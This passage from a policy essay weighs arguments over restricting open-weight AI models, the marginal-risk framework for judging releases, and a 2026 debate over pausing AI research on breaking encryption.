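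Masnick also argues from history. He writes that Linux became the base of the open internet and that an open-weight model may become the base of the next generation of software. He concludes that American restrictions would guarantee that developers build on foreign models. His claim is about where the technology will come from, not whether it will exist. It seems plausible as long as the best open models are Chinese, but a narrow rule for the few most dangerous models would leave American companies free to release all the others.

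*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026), an essay for the Journal of Democracy, makes an argument that barely depends on the history of software. Alex Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has trained dissidents and reformers to use AI. He points out that a company running a closed model can read what users type, and that governments can demand those records. Closed models also usually require a credit card, which excludes many people living under authoritarian governments. A model on the user's own computer avoids both problems.

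Gladstein calls open weights the only way for a dissident to use AI without leaking information. A private service that dissidents could trust would refute this claim, though it is hard to see how a dissident could verify that a service deserved that trust. His examples of software built by activists, such as apps for the families of political prisoners, mainly show that AI agents are useful. They support open weights only where a closed agent would have put someone in danger. He also concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the agents that activists need.

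### The case for limits

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei proposed that instead of banning open-weight models, the United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worried that developers cannot easily monitor or restrict the use of released weights, and cannot withdraw them.

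Amodei wants tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous, so he relies less on precedent than the signatories do. His one historical comparison is to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid vaccines. He uses it to argue that defence against a new virus would take years even in the best case, while an attacker with a capable model might need much less time. The signatories' example of defenders finding and repairing software faults does not rebut this, because defence can be fast in software. Neither example shows how much a particular model would help an attacker.

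Amodei's proposals on China also rest on a counterfactual. He writes that without American chips China cannot build more powerful models than the United States, and that distillation brings Chinese models within a few months of American ones. US officials had accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Masnick replies that several people he consulted could not see how, since Fable 5 had been available only briefly. If they are right, Chinese developers have other ways to catch up, and action against distillation would slow them less than Amodei expects. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from weaker competition, although Amodei denies that this is his aim.

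*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also argues that decisions about release should depend on demonstrated safety instead of "ideology or precedent", with stricter conditions for riskier models. In her newsletter, Farahany summarizes an argument for the opposite default, that governments should first gather evidence and avoid premature restrictions, because some risks, such as bias, are reasons for openness while others are reasons for closure. Both sides ask for evidence, but they disagree about whether developers may release a model before that evidence exists. The history of open source cannot settle this disagreement, because it contains few releases whose possible harm was both grave and irreversible.

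In *Where the Weight Lies*, an analysis for Lawfare, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) also ask what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answers depend largely on whom the ban covers. Amodei argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. A piece in Tech Policy Press argues for a different ban, on dangerous models that have failed safety assessments. People usually get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

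Supporters of limits use analogies too. The Tech Policy Press article compares a ban on dangerous models to gun laws, which it credits with large gains in public safety even though some criminals still get guns. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices. Both comparisons need the same scrutiny as the one with Linux. One person can copy a model for thousands of others at almost no cost, but guns and cars can't be copied this way. A ban could still reduce misuse by making large models harder to run, but copies already in circulation would limit the reduction.

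### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

If a model explains how to grow a dangerous microbe, for example, researchers should compare it with a search engine, a textbook and the models already available. Kapoor and colleagues also asked them to consider existing defences, how easily people could build new ones, and how uncertain the estimates are. They applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse and found the research too incomplete to establish the marginal risk. The risk without the model is a counterfactual, but it concerns the near future and researchers can test some of the substitutes, so it is much easier to estimate than what would have happened without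 Linux.

Later that year the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same approach and advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them immediately. OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. It trained a version to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this standard shifts as existing models become more capable, and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests.

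If each new model is compared only with the previous one, small increases in harm can add up to a large one. Suppose each model raises the expected harm by 5 percent over the previous one, and everyone considers 5 percent too small to block a release. After ten releases, the expected harm is 63 percent higher. Each developer may be right that holding back its own model would change little, because a competitor would release a similar one. But a government that can set rules for all developers should consider a different counterfactual, in which none of the ten releases happens. It should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before the first release.

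Developers of closed models use the argument too. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability that had worried the government. The Next Web noted that the letter's signatories made much the same case in July. However, Anthropic can switch off its model if the comparison proves wrong, which nobody can do with published weights.

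If a similar model is already available on the same terms, releasing a new one adds little risk but also little benefit. An advocate who argues that attackers already have equivalent tools should therefore explain what honest users would gain that they don't already have. Lower prices, privacy and control may be good answers, but the advocate can't count everything the model does as a benefit of releasing it.

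### Whether to slow research on breaking codes

The same kind of argument arose in December 2026 over cryptography. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US government that their AI systems were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results.

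On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, new methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the new standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid.

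The day before the statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but should not slow down. She writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that modern cryptography is strong largely because researchers spent decades attacking it in the open, and that nobody can assume a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The security researcher Matt Blaze, who does not like the AI industry, agrees with her on the main point, writing, "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers" (Blaze, 2026).

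Goldwasser's historical claim explains why people trust codes that have survived many attacks. That process depended on outsiders being able to read and check the attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her article but have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods. This is consistent with her call for careful disclosure, and Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) also defends waiting in some cases. But while the methods stay secret, most cryptographers can't use them to test other systems, so one of the support factors behind the earlier success is missing.

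Two companies found weaknesses independently, which is some direct evidence for her claim about containment, and a third could probably do the same. The evidence is weaker than it looks because both companies work at the frontier with similar techniques and have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. They are also withholding the exact dates, which would help outsiders judge how far behind a less advanced laboratory might be.

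GCHQ's secret discovery of public-key cryptography shows that such a gap can last for years. Even a short gap would be valuable now, because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027. A pause that kept an adversary from getting an attack until then would protect those systems, even if the adversary found the attack a month later. Supporters of a pause therefore need to argue only that it would delay an adversary, and showing that China would eventually make the same discoveries does not refute that argument.

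A pause could also delay the defence. The companies' findings contributed to the NSA's warning and led the companies to bring forward their own plans by years. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because engineers were already replacing the old methods and still choosing some of the new ones. A weakness found now is easier to fix than one found after everyone has switched.

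The decision depends mostly on whether the companies can keep the results from being stolen, and on whether further research would give defenders a warning they don't already have. If officials expect theft, continuing the research could give China an attack sooner than its own laboratories would find one. Goldwasser's point that adversaries can make discoveries themselves does not address that risk. Better security around the results would reduce the risk without stopping the research.
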